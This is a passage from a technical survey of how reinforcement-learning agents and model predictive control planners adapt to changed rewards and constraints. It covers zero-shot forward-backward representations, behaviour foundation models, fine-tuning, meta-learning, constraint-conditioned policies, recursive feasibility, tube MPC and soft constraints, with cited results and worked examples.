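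More dimensions do not necessarily make a better agent, because they make training harder. FB usually trains on random task vectors. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows that in a high-dimensional space, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to anything the body can do, so all policies earn about the same reward and the agent has little to learn from. The average variance in return between policies is the total variance of their accumulated features divided by *d*, the number of dimensions. If the total stays the same, going from 50 to 1,000 dimensions cuts the average variance by a factor of 20. On the cheetah and walker, two simulated bodies, performance with random vectors fell almost to failure at 750 and 1,000 dimensions.

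Bendib and colleagues instead took task vectors from stretches of recorded behaviour. This method improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average and was much more robust in high dimensions, but it leaves the agent less prepared for behaviour that is possible yet rare in the recordings.

Di Ventura and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in a maze with 104 states, small enough to compute every error exactly. As *d* grew, FB's factorization error fell while its learning error rose. Successor features had different sources of error, but their total error was comparable to FB's.

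### Weak data and humanoid bodies

All of these methods learn only from the states and actions in their data. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that FB overestimates the value of actions missing from the data. As the dataset became smaller and less varied, FB predicted higher values even though its policies earned little reward. In one maze, he removed every leftward action from the dataset and asked for policies to reach two goals. FB reached neither, while a version of FB that lowers its value estimates for missing actions reached both.

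In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025), FB also predicted impossible negative numbers of visits. The paper's method, BREEZE, restricts the value estimates and the policy to actions near the recorded ones. On data from a broad exploration method, BREEZE scored 693 on the walker and 725 on a four-legged robot, while FB scored 661 and 671. With only 100,000 recorded steps, BREEZE dropped to 525 and 474, and FB to 264 and 176. These scores come from the best point in each training run, which nobody can pick before knowing the reward, so real performance could be lower for both methods.

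Researchers have also scaled FB up into *behaviour foundation models*, which are policies trained on broad data to accept many tasks as prompts. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) introduced Meta Motivo, a model of this kind for a simulated humanoid. Its training method, FB-CPR, adds a term that keeps the policies close to recorded human movement. The same model can then imitate a motion, reach a pose or maximize a reward.

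Imitating human movement seems to matter a lot for such a complex body. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 11 for plain FB and 75 for FB-CPR on eight crawling tasks. The FB-CPR scores come from the earlier paper, and the comparison treats FB-CPR as an oracle, so the added term may not explain the whole gap.

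Even FB-CPR struggles with tasks unlike the recordings it was trained on, including movements on the ground. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) praises the naturalness of Motivo's motion, but the original paper reports some unnatural movements, especially when the humanoid falls or stands. The model receives information only about the humanoid's body, so it cannot navigate a room or handle objects. The paper suggests that these abilities might require planning at test time or fast adaptation.

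*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. To help the policy transfer from simulation to the real robot, training varied the physics and gave the policy a history of observations. The robot can track motions, reach goal poses and follow rewards without further training. *BFM-Zero* also includes a few-shot mode that uses optimization to adapt the robot when the first choice of policy is not good enough.

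### Guiding a policy that never saw the task

Most of these systems train an *actor*, a policy network that takes the task vector as an input, because checking every action is impractical when actions are continuous. The actor and the value estimates then depend on each other. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach point out that standard convergence proofs do not cover this loop. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns which states the data-collecting policy visits and trains an actor to improve on that policy once. They report a 24% average improvement in zero-shot performance over FB.

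Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) go further with Actor-Free Behavior-Induced Representations (ABI), which train no task-conditioned actor. ABI learns successor features for short sequences of actions, on the assumption that the agent will afterwards behave like the policy that collected the data. A separate imitation policy, which knows nothing about the task, proposes sequences. When a user supplies a reward, ABI works as follows:

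1. It evaluates the reward on up to 10,000 stored states and fits a task vector to the results.
2. The imitation policy proposes 16 sequences of eight actions from the current state.
3. ABI scores each sequence by multiplying its successor features by the task vector.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and repeats from step 2.

The dot product in step 3 blurs small targets, so for tasks with sparse goals, a second network trained without rewards replaces it. ABI can also use the gradient of the score to adjust the proposals.

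The assumption about later behaviour is wrong, since the agent will still be guided, but ABI only needs to rank the proposals correctly. The rewards earned during the eight actions don't depend on the assumption, and an error that is the same for every proposal doesn't change the ranking. The assumption can change the ranking only if guidance improves on the data-collecting policy by more from some end states than from others. For example, the data-collecting policy might do equally well from two end states while the guided policy does much better from one of them. Yao and colleagues tested the ranking on the walker by carrying out eight proposals from each of 48 states. ABI's choice achieved 87% of the estimated possible gain over a random choice, compared with 32% for TD-JEPA, a leading method based on successor features.

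The following table shows average results on 65 tasks. The control tasks involve three simulated bodies and a point mass, and are scored by total reward. The goal tasks involve mazes and moving objects.

| Method | Control tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FB | 648 | 39.0% |
| HILP | 620 | 38.0% |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 38.0% |
| One-step FB, rerun by Yao and colleagues | 216 | 14.1% |
| Imitation policy alone | 58 | 3.0% |
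| ABI, best of 16 proposals | 573 | 38.6% |
| ABI, gradient and ranking | 655 | 31.6% |

ABI turned a nearly useless policy into one that roughly matches the best trained actors. One-step FB's low scores are hard to reconcile with the 24% improvement its developers report. The FB scores come from another paper, so the comparison is not controlled. The scores may be low because a single improvement on a weak data-collecting policy still leaves a weak policy. Di Ventura and colleagues give this as the reason one-step FB has no guarantee of optimality.

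ABI's performance also depends heavily on its data. Adjusting proposals by gradient improved results on the control tasks, where the data came from broad exploration, but worsened them on the goal tasks, where the data was narrow and the gradient could lead to actions whose values ABI had never learned. When ABI worked from direct state measurements, no form of guidance solved the two-cube moving task. With camera images, ABI had a higher success rate than TD-JEPA at manipulating objects (37.0% against 21.9%) but a lower score on the control tasks (348 against 629).

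ABI also improved other policies without retraining. It raised the success rate of TD-JEPA's own actor on the goal tasks from 30.3% to 39.7%. In practice this is close to replanning, since the agent compares candidate sequences at every step. But ABI uses a learned summary to look up where each sequence leads, so it has no predicted trajectory to check against a new rule.

### Rewards and rules that a task vector loses

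A task vector can only describe a reward using the features that training preserved. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that better task sampling cannot recover a reward outside the span of those features. If the features omit the rug, a penalty for crossing it does not change the robot's behaviour. A planner has the same problem if its model omits the rug, but otherwise it can use any formula involving the rug.

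Computing the task vector also requires states with known rewards. Bendib and colleagues use 5,120 per task. If the reward is a formula, a computer can label stored states almost instantly, but 5,120 human judgements would be a lot of work. Random samples can also miss rare dangers. If one stored state in 10,000 is at the edge of a cliff, there is a 60% chance that a sample of 5,120 contains none, and then *z* won't reflect the penalty for the cliff. Jeen also found that noisy observations can make FB misidentify the task.

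When a user can name the dangerous states, Touati and Ollivier add them to the task vector directly:

$$z=B(\text{goal})-\lambda\sum_i B(\text{forbidden}_i).$$

In the maze and Ms. Pacman examples shown, the resulting policies reached the goal and avoided the forbidden places. But the constraint is soft, and even a large λ doesn't guarantee safety, because a low-dimensional *B* may blur the boundary of the forbidden region.

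Successor features can also estimate how long each old policy would spend on the rug, so an agent could rule out policies that exceed a limit. But the estimate may not hold under GPI, because the agent keeps switching between policies. Di Ventura and colleagues describe Proto Successor Measure, which finds a policy at test time by solving an optimization problem in which visits are linear in the unknowns. In principle, someone could add a cap on expected time on the rug to that problem. The cap would limit only the average, so a robot that stayed off the rug in nine runs and crossed it in the tenth could still satisfy it.

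Rules about order are a more basic difficulty. Visiting the kitchen and then the dock involves the same two places as the reverse, so rewarding those places gives the same task vector for both orders. The designers could add a record of visited places to the state, but only before training. A planner can check the order directly on each trajectory it simulates.

### Supplying a planner's terminal value

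Successor features and FB can also solve the planner's problem of a stale terminal value. The planner recomputes *w* or *z* when the reward changes and scores the end of each plan with

$$\bar V(x)=\max_i\max_a\psi^{\pi_i}(x,a)\cdot w\qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar V(x)=\max_a F(x,a,z)\cdot z.$$

In the corridor where the goal moved from cell 0 to cell 10, the old values kept a three-step planner at the wrong end. With values recomputed for cell 10, the same planner would head for the new goal, because the best plan to the right would score 0.656 and the best plan to the left would score 0.349. The bound on the loss from a wrong terminal value still applies, but its error term now depends on how well the representation expresses the new reward rather than how much the reward has changed.

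FB and planning complement each other because FB tends to blur local detail but keep long-range structure, while a planner scores the next few steps exactly and needs only a rough estimate of what follows. The planner can also enforce hard constraints within its horizon, although the terminal value may still favour states from which a later violation is hard to avoid.

If the successor features, model and search are exact and there are no added constraints, a planner that uses successor features for its terminal value does at least as well under the new reward as the best old policy from the same state. This is because each value in the first formula is the return of an old policy that the agent could follow, so the terminal value is never higher than what the agent can achieve. The guarantee is weaker with learned networks, and the planner still has to search at every step.

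## When is fine-tuning or adapting a policy better than replanning?

Reiter and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning "needs retraining" when the cost function changes. This is true of a policy trained for one fixed objective, but there are several exceptions, including zero-shot agents.

| Option | Preparation | Needs when the objective changes | Do the policy's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
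| Fine-tuning | Training on an old task | Experience with the new reward, and training time | Yes |
| Meta-learning by gradient (MAML) | Training on many related tasks | Some rewarded trials and a few updates | Yes |
| Meta-learning by inference (PEARL) | Training on many related tasks | A few rewarded trials | No |
| Conditioning | Training on a range of goals, commands or limits | A new input value | No |
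| Steering a frozen policy | Training a policy and often a world model | A way to score actions, and extra computation per decision | No |

### Fine-tuning on a new reward

Fine-tuning continues training from the old weights with the new reward. It can take a policy far beyond its old behaviour, which is how retrained policies overtook Residual-MPPI after 4 million steps of experience. The amount of experience needed depends on how much of the old training is still useful.

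In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) let a MuZero agent explore with no task reward, only a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and then fine-tuned it on specific tasks. They compared it with a similar agent that had no model. One test was Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, such as gathering resources and building tools. The agents explored for 150 million steps and were then fine-tuned on the game's reward for 1 million. The score is an average of success rates that favours unlocking hard achievements over repeating easy ones.

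| Exploration | Fine-tuning | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model | With a model | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| With a model | Without a model | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Without a model | With a model | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Without a model | Without a model | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | With a model | 4.4 | 8.5 |

To find out which parts of MuZero mattered, the researchers reset some of them before fine-tuning on Crafter. Keeping the dynamics model and the policy prior helped most. Keeping the reward and value predictions that MuZero makes from real observations added nothing, presumably because it had learned them for the exploration bonus. The policy prior came from broad exploration and suggested actions useful for many goals, whereas a prior from a narrow old task can hinder a search.

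The benefits were smaller elsewhere. In RoboDesk, a simulated arm works with the same objects throughout and only the reward changes. Exploration made learning faster, especially on harder tasks such as lifting a ball, but an agent trained from scratch reached the same final level. In Meta-World, the agent explored ten tasks and then learned five others with unfamiliar objects. It had a small lead over an agent trained from scratch, but only for about the first 20 million frames. Walker and colleagues suspect that the agent's knowledge of the arm didn't help enough because it knew nothing about the new objects.

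All these agents had to learn the new reward from experience. The study therefore shows that a model can speed up fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether planning with a written reward would have made fine-tuning unnecessary.

### Updating the policy and the model together

An agent with both a policy and a world model can fine-tune either or both. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *AdaWM*, tested this choice on a simulated car. They trained it for 12 hours to turn right in moderate traffic, then fine-tuned it for one hour on each new task. Their method estimates at each step how badly the model and the policy fit the new task, and updates whichever fits worse. The table gives success rates.

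| Fine-tuning | Roundabout | Right turn, dense traffic | Left turn, moderate traffic | Left turn, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 32% | 28% | 35% |
| Policy only | 72% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Model only | 60% | 48% | 68% | 63% |
| Alternating | 52% | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| AdaWM | 82% | 66% | 72% | 70% |

Alternating between updating the model and updating the policy did worse than updating the policy alone on every task. Updating only the model made the policy fit the new task less and less well, and updating only the policy had the opposite effect. In the left-turn example, performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning under every strategy tested. In a real car, that drop would happen on the road unless the fine-tuning took place in simulation.

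The reward formula stayed the same, and only the routes and traffic changed. If someone changed the reward on a familiar route, the model might not need an update, and fine-tuning could waste time or make the model worse.

### Learning how to adapt

*Meta-learning* trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Its best-known form is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML looks for starting weights θ that a small amount of fine-tuning can turn into a good policy for any of the training tasks. It has two loops:

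$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

The inner loop runs the current policy on task *i*, measures its loss $L_i$ (the negative of its return) and takes a gradient step of size α to get adapted weights $\theta_i'$. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights, with step size β, to lower the loss *after* adaptation. Only the inner loop runs at test time.

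Suppose a policy consists of one number, a robot's speed θ. Task A is to stand still, with loss θ²/2, and task B is to move at speed 3, with loss 2(θ−3)². Ordinary training on both tasks settles at θ = 2.4, where the total loss is 3.6. With step size α = 0.2, MAML settles at θ = 0.6, where the total loss is 11.7. But after one gradient step on each task separately, the total loss is 0.58 starting from 0.6 and 1.87 starting from 2.4. MAML starts closer to task A's target speed because a gradient step makes slower progress on that task.

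PEARL, from Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, adapts without changing any weights. Its policy takes a *task variable* *z* as an extra input. A second network estimates *z* from a collection *c* of recorded steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state:

$$q(z|c)\;\propto\;\prod_n \Psi(z|c_n).$$

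Each factor Ψ is a bell curve over possible values of *z*, computed from one step. PEARL multiplies these curves together, so its estimate of *z* narrows as it collects more steps. In a new task, PEARL draws a *z* from its initial distribution, acts on it for a whole episode, updates the distribution and draws again.

MAML and PEARL both did well on the simulated robots of their time. MAML adapted to new running speeds and directions in two or three gradient updates. On most of these tasks, each update used 20 episodes of 200 steps, so three updates took 12,000 rewarded steps. Rakelly and colleagues evaluated PEARL after only two such episodes, or 400 steps.

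A planner with a written reward needs no trials because it can compute the reward of any simulated plan, whereas MAML and PEARL have to discover the reward by acting. If the new objective penalizes crossing the rug, they can learn this only by crossing it. Learning this way would be unacceptable if the hazard were a cliff edge. MAML and PEARL make more sense when nobody can write the reward down but a person or a sensor can score what the robot did, because a planner would then have to learn a reward function before it could search.

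Adaptation also depends on the training tasks. MAML's starting weights are good for the tasks sampled in training, such as cheetah speeds between 0 and 2, and PEARL's second network learns to distinguish only the tasks it was trained on. Both methods were originally tested on tasks from their training distributions. If no training task penalized the rug, PEARL may have no value of *z* that represents "avoid the rug", however many trials it gets.

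Recent evidence on adapting policies to unfamiliar tasks is discouraging. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) retested MAML and RL², whose policy adapts by reading its own history of states, actions and rewards. They trained the agents on 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks and gave them ten episodes to adapt to each of five new ones. They call the results "modest" and note that current methods struggle less when only the position of the goal or object changes. Training MAML on more tasks made almost no difference.

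Even the scale of the reward mattered. Meta-World has two sets of reward functions for its tasks. For picking up and placing an object, the reward reaches about 1,200 per step in the first set and 10 in the second. RL² did much worse with the first set, probably because the raw rewards are among its inputs. Multiplying every reward by 120 would not change which plans a CEM planner chooses, because it uses rewards only to rank them.

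### Policies that take the goal or limit as an input

If designers know which parts of the objective will change, they can make those parts inputs to the policy. Finn and colleagues used such a policy as an upper bound on MAML's performance, since a policy that receives the goal as input doesn't have to infer it.

Legged robots usually work this way. In *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), the robot receives a random velocity command of up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction in every training episode. The reward depends on how well the robot follows the command, so a single policy learns to walk at many speeds. At test time, an operator changes the speed by changing the command.

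How well a policy follows commands outside its trained range depends on the terrain. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that a robot still responded to commands beyond its training range, but above 1 m/s it could not accurately match the commanded speed on waves, stairs and obstacles. Training one policy for more types of terrain can also reduce the range of commands it follows. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) tested 1,681 combinations of forward and turning speed and found that policies trained for one type of terrain followed a broader range of commands than a single policy trained for all of them, although the difference on flat ground was under 5%.

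A policy can also take a safety limit as an input. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of some cost below a threshold ε. The cost might count the steps a robot spends outside a permitted area. Their method, CCPO, has two stages:

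1. It collects experience at a few thresholds and learns the values of reward and cost as dot products, $Q(s,a|\epsilon)=\psi(s,a)\cdot z(\epsilon)$. As with successor features, one factor depends on the state and action, while the other depends only on the threshold, so it can estimate values for thresholds it has not tried.
2. For each threshold, it solves an optimization problem that sets a price λ on cost. It then trains the policy to favour actions with a high reward value minus λ times their cost value.

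The researchers collected data at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at 13 thresholds from 10 to 70. The table shows how far each method exceeded the limit on average at the ten thresholds without training data.

| Task | CCPO | Threshold as a plain input (SAC) | Blend of two fixed policies (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car, circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
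| Drone, run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant, run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

Adding the threshold to the policy's inputs worked badly on its own, so the training method matters a lot. CCPO was much safer on most tasks, but on the ant task the blended policies almost never exceeded the limit and earned only 8% less reward. Four of the ten new thresholds were outside the range 20 to 60, and the averages don't show whether CCPO did worse on those. CCPO's theoretical bound on violations applies only to thresholds inside an interval that the training thresholds divide evenly.

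Other threshold-conditioned policies handle extreme cost limits poorly. *GAS* (2026) found that on complex tasks, an earlier method, CDT, broke tight limits and was too cautious under loose ones. Newer methods try to correct this by adjusting the cost penalty automatically during training (*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) or by switching between several trained policies to meet the user's limit (*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

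All of these methods let the user tighten or loosen a constraint the policy was trained with, but not add a new kind of constraint. For example, a policy trained with a limit on speeding can follow a stricter limit on speeding, but not a limit on crossing the rug.

### Steering a frozen policy

Steering does not change the policy's weights, only which of its possible actions the robot carries out. When a world model predicts the results of those actions, steering is a form of replanning in which the policy supplies the candidate actions.

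*Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (Qi, Yin et al., 2025) adds such a planner to a policy trained by imitating human demonstrations. The policy proposes short sequences of actions, a video model predicts the result of each, and a reward network scores the predictions. The planner can pick the highest-scoring proposal, improve proposals by following the gradient of the reward, or do both. In one simulated task, the robot has to push a block into a target position. The task score is the fraction of the target that the block covers.

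| Method | Score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.642 | 0.46 |
| Best of 50 proposals | 0.698 | 5.8 |
| Best of 100 proposals | 0.739 | 11.7 |
| One proposal, 25 gradient steps | 0.791 | 39.1 |
| Ten proposals, 25 gradient steps each | 0.882 | 374.1 |

Planners that searched without the policy's proposals scored below 0.2, so the policy was essential. But it also limits how much steering can change behavior, as the old policy did for Residual-MPPI. Because the reward measured success on the original task, the experiment shows that planning can improve a policy but doesn't show that it can redirect one to a new goal.

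*DREAMSTEER* (2026) steers a general-purpose robot policy with a world model and a language-conditioned value model, without fine-tuning any of the three on the target task. *Latent Policy Steering with Embodiment-Agnostic Pretrained World Models* (2025) notes that steering can also select actions that obey safety constraints. *VLS* (2026) points out that steering with a world model can be sensitive to model errors and to the computation it requires. Planning in general has the same weaknesses.

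### When retraining pays for itself

Suppose retraining a policy takes 36,000 seconds of computation, after which each decision takes 0.001 seconds. A planner can use the new objective at once but takes 0.1 seconds per decision, close to what Zhou and colleagues measured for D-MPC. After *N* decisions, the two have used the same amount of computation when

$$0.1N=36{,}000+0.001N,\qquad N=\frac{36{,}000}{0.099}\approx 364{,}000.$$

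At ten decisions a second, planning takes about ten hours to use as much computation as retraining once. If the objective changes every hour, retraining each time uses about ten times as much computation as planning. If it changes once a month and the robot works around the clock, planning uses about 72 times as much as retraining. A hundred robots that share one retrained policy reach the break-even point in about six minutes.

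Retraining saves time after far fewer decisions when the planner is slow. In Qi and colleagues' test, picking the best of 100 proposals adds 11.3 seconds to each decision, so 36,000 seconds of retraining would save time overall after about 3,200 decisions. With their slowest method, it would take only 96. These figures assume that a retrained policy could match the planner's score, which Qi and colleagues did not test.

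This calculation leaves out the experience needed for retraining, which can cost more to collect on a real robot than the computation does. It also leaves out the delay while the robot retrains. If retraining takes ten hours, the robot can pursue its new goal during that time only by planning. The planner's decisions can then serve as training data for the new policy, much as Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to imitate D-MPC.

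Replanning must also meet the deadline for each decision, even if its average compute use is low. A robot that must react within 0.02 seconds cannot wait 0.1 seconds for a new plan, even if its objective rarely changes. On real robots, Qi and colleagues' planner took about 3 seconds per decision, which was fast enough for pushing a block and folding clothes but would be far too slow for driving.

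### Forgetting and revalidation

Fine-tuning can overwrite skills a policy learned for its old task. A saved copy of the old weights solves this if the user only wants to switch back, but it doesn't help if the new task still needs the old skills. With a planner, the user can return to the old objective by restoring the old formula, as long as the planner's model hasn't changed.

*Dream to Remember* (2026) avoids forgetting by training a small separate network inside a world model. The frozen policy turns noise into actions, and the small network chooses the noise. Sampling noise from the original distribution again restores the old policy exactly. But because the small network trains on simulated experience, it can learn to exploit the world model's errors, just as a planner can.

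A fine-tuned policy is a new controller, so test results for the old one don't apply to it. A higher success rate also doesn't guarantee that the new policy is as safe. At the roundabout in the driving experiment, fine-tuning only the policy raised success from 40% to 72%, but the average time to collision, a measure of the car's safety margin, fell from 0.95 to 0.46. Wang, Ye and colleagues' selective method raised both success and time to collision.

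A planner with a new objective needs new tests too, since it may visit states where its model is wrong. Its model and search code stay the same, so engineers can focus on the new cost and the model's accuracy along the new plans. Conditioned policies have the advantage that their inputs cover a known range, so engineers can test the whole range before anyone uses the robot, as the terrain study did with its 1,681 speed combinations. Engineers can't test a planner on every formula a user might later give it.

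## How does a planner take on a new constraint and keep to it?

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If someone adds a no-go line 8 metres ahead, the planner can apply it at its next decision as one extra condition in *h*, but no plan satisfies it. Even under full braking, the car crosses the line at about 4.5 m/s and stops 2 metres beyond it. If the person had added the line 0.3 seconds earlier, the car would have had 11 metres and could have stopped in time.

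### Staying out of traps

A planner can get into the same trouble with a limit it has had from the start. Suppose the line is 30 metres ahead, the cost function rewards speed and the horizon is half a second. At 10 m/s the car covers 5 metres within the horizon, so driving at full speed violates no constraint in the plan until the car is 5 metres from the line. That is too late to brake, because the car needs 10 metres to stop.

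*Recursive feasibility* rules this out. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (2020) defines it as a guarantee that if the planning problem has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next. A longer horizon can provide this guarantee. A two-second horizon is enough here because the car can stop completely in that time.

The alternative is to require every plan to end in a *terminal safe set*, a set of states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. For the car, the speed *v* and remaining distance *d* at the end of a plan must satisfy *d* ≥ *v*²/10. A car in this set can always brake to a stop before the line, so even a half-second horizon is safe.

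*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) gives the usual proof that a planner that starts with a valid plan will have one at every later step. After the planner carries out the first action of a valid plan, the remaining actions are still valid. Adding a safe action at the end, such as braking, makes them a complete plan for the next step, which the planner can use if it doesn't find a better one.

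The proof assumes that the limits do not become stricter. In *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024), the old plan stays valid because the set of permitted states for each future moment never shrinks. In *Adaptive Stochastic Predictive Control from Noisy Data* (2024), the guarantee holds while the controller adapts because the constraint sets only grow. When a person adds a limit, the permitted set shrinks, and the guarantee no longer holds until the planner finds a plan that is valid under the new limit and ends in a safe set that matches it.

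Finding such a set is easy for a car on a straight road and hard for most robots. Yin, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, note that practitioners rarely use terminal sets and that computing one numerically becomes infeasible beyond about five state variables. They train a network to approximate one instead. Let *g*(*x*) be positive in forbidden states. For a chosen policy π, the network estimates

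$$V(x_0)=\max_{k\ge 0}\,g(x_k^{\pi}),$$

the worst value of *g* that the agent would ever meet by following π. If *V* is zero or less, π is a safe way to continue.

They tested this on a simulated racing car with a 15-step horizon and only 30 sampled plans per search. MPPI crashed in 98% of trials and CEM in 100%. A planner that used *g* itself in place of *V* crashed in 46%. The planner with the learned *V* crashed in 4%, although it also used a better sampling method. In another simulation, a drone with the learned *V* began to descend before any obstacle came within its horizon. But the network learns *V* for one forbidden region. Adding another region makes *V* out of date, just as changing the goal does to a learned value function.

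### Leaving room for error

Real robots also drift from their plans. Suppose a robot's position changes by

$$x^+=x+u+w,$$

where *u* is the action and *w* is an unknown disturbance of at most 0.05 in either direction. The position must not exceed 1.0. If a plan runs right up to 1.0, the slightest push outward breaks the limit. *Constraint tightening* avoids this by planning against a stricter limit.

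To find the right margin, let *z* be the planned position and *v* the planned action, so that *z*⁺ = *z* + *v*. The robot corrects half of its error *e* = *x* − *z* at each step by using *u* = *v* − 0.5*e*. Subtracting the two equations gives

$$e^+=0.5\,e+w.$$

If the error is at most 0.1 now, it is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 at the next step. A robot that starts on its plan therefore stays within 0.1 of it. The planner can keep the real position within 1.0 by keeping the planned position within 0.9. The corrections use up to 0.05 of the available input, so the planner must also lower the input limit by 0.05.

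Without the correction, the error can grow by 0.05 at every step. The margin reaches 0.5 after ten steps, which halves the permitted range, and equals the limit after twenty. The robot would correct its course by replanning, but a planner that leaves future corrections out of its predictions still has to allow for the full drift. Reiter and colleagues call these predictions unrealistically conservative.

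*Tube MPC* applies the same reasoning in several dimensions. The tube is the region around the plan that the real state cannot leave, and the planner keeps the whole tube inside the limits. For a linear system with fixed feedback, the tube's size depends on the dynamics, the feedback and the disturbance, but not on the limits. An engineer can therefore compute the tube once and use it to tighten any limit added later.

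*Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) gave a diffusion planner new forbidden regions at test time. With a margin of 2.5 cm, the planner reached its goal without a violation in 100% of runs in one layout and 98% in another.

If the disturbance follows a bell curve, no finite margin covers every case. A *chance constraint* allows a small probability of violation. Suppose *w* has a standard deviation of 0.025 and the robot again corrects half of its error. The standard deviation of the error settles at 0.029, and a margin of 0.047 keeps the position within the limit 95% of the time. The 95% applies to each step separately, so a robot that follows the tightened limit closely would still break the real one at about one step in twenty. To make a whole ten-step plan 95% safe, a cautious planner can allow a 0.5% risk at each step, which raises the margin to 0.074.

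These margins are only as reliable as the probabilities they are based on, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out. When the probabilities are estimated from data, even recursive feasibility can become uncertain. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) guarantees it only with a stated probability, because the estimated tubes may be too small.

### When no plan satisfies the new limit

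The usual remedy for the car 8 metres from the line is a soft constraint. A *slack variable* *s* ≥ 0 measures how far a plan exceeds the limit. The planner replaces *h* ≥ 0 with *h* ≥ −*s* and adds a penalty ρ*s* to the cost. If ρ is large, the car brakes fully and stops 2 metres past the line.

A linear penalty like this one can be *exact*, meaning that the planner obeys the limit whenever a valid plan exists. Suppose the task is to minimize (*x* − 2)² with *x* no greater than 1. At *x* = 1, increasing *x* lowers the objective at a rate of 2 per unit. Any weight ρ above 2 therefore keeps *x* at 1, while ρ = 1 gives *x* = 1.5. A squared penalty is never exact, and even a weight of 10 gives *x* ≈ 1.09.

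The weight needed depends on the objective. Multiplying the task cost by ten raises the threshold from 2 to 20, so a weight of 5 that used to enforce the limit now lets *x* reach 1.75. Anyone who changes a planner's goal should therefore recheck its soft constraints, even if the limits are the same.

The slack also has to measure the right thing. If the no-go line is the near edge of a tram track and the penalty counts the seconds the car spends on the track, the best-scoring plan may be to drive straight across. A penalty on distance past the line would instead make the car stop on the rails.

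When some constraints matter more than others, a planner can handle them in order of priority without choosing weights. It first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important constraint. It then holds that violation fixed, does the same for the next constraint, and minimizes the task cost last. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* uses a related idea for uncertain hazards. Its controller minimizes the probability of a violation instead of requiring a fixed level of safety, so the problem remains solvable when the uncertainty changes.

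An operator who lowers a car's speed limit from 10 to 5 m/s can phase in the change. The car cannot slow down instantly, but it can follow a limit that falls by 5 m/s each second, reaching the new speed after one second. This works for limits that people choose, but not for physical obstacles such as a wall.

A planner can also store a backup plan that ends in a safe state, and follow it if the next search fails. Before the robot moves, *JEPA-Shield* (2026) checks the first part of a plan and keeps it only if the robot could then switch to a backup manoeuvre and stay within the limits, allowing for prediction error. Predictive safety filters apply similar checks to the actions of any controller. When someone adds a limit, the planner has to recheck any stored backup, because it was only checked against the old limits.

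### Keeping a changed target within reach

Moving a target can also make a planning problem infeasible, because many controllers require every plan to end at or near the target. *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (Krupa, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) gives an example equivalent to a cart with a maximum acceleration of 0.5, a maximum speed of 2 and positions between −10 and 10. Starting from rest, the cart can travel at most 3 units and stop again within the five-step horizon. If its plans must end at rest on the target and an operator moves the target to 8, no valid plan exists.

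Limon and colleagues solved this problem in 2008 by letting the planner choose an intermediate target, the *artificial reference*. In its simplest form, the planner solves

$$\min_{u,\,x_a,\,u_a}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k-x_a,\;u_k-u_a)+V_o(y_a-y_r).$$

Here $x_a$ is a state in which the system can rest within its limits, $u_a$ is the action that holds it there, and $y_a$ is the resulting output. Each plan must end at $x_a$. The *offset cost* $V_o$ penalizes the distance between $y_a$ and the operator's target $y_r$. The planner first steers the cart towards a point within reach and moves that point towards 8 as the cart travels. If the operator asks for 12, the cart settles just short of 10.

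The requested target appears only in the cost, so changing it cannot make a valid plan invalid. Krupa and colleagues state this as a theorem for linear systems with an exact model, and a tube version covers bounded disturbances. Under the theorem, an operator can request any target, even an impossible one, but the theorem does not cover new limits, because these change the constraints. The method also adds variables to the problem. If the offset cost is too small, the cart may approach its target less efficiently than it would with an ordinary controller.

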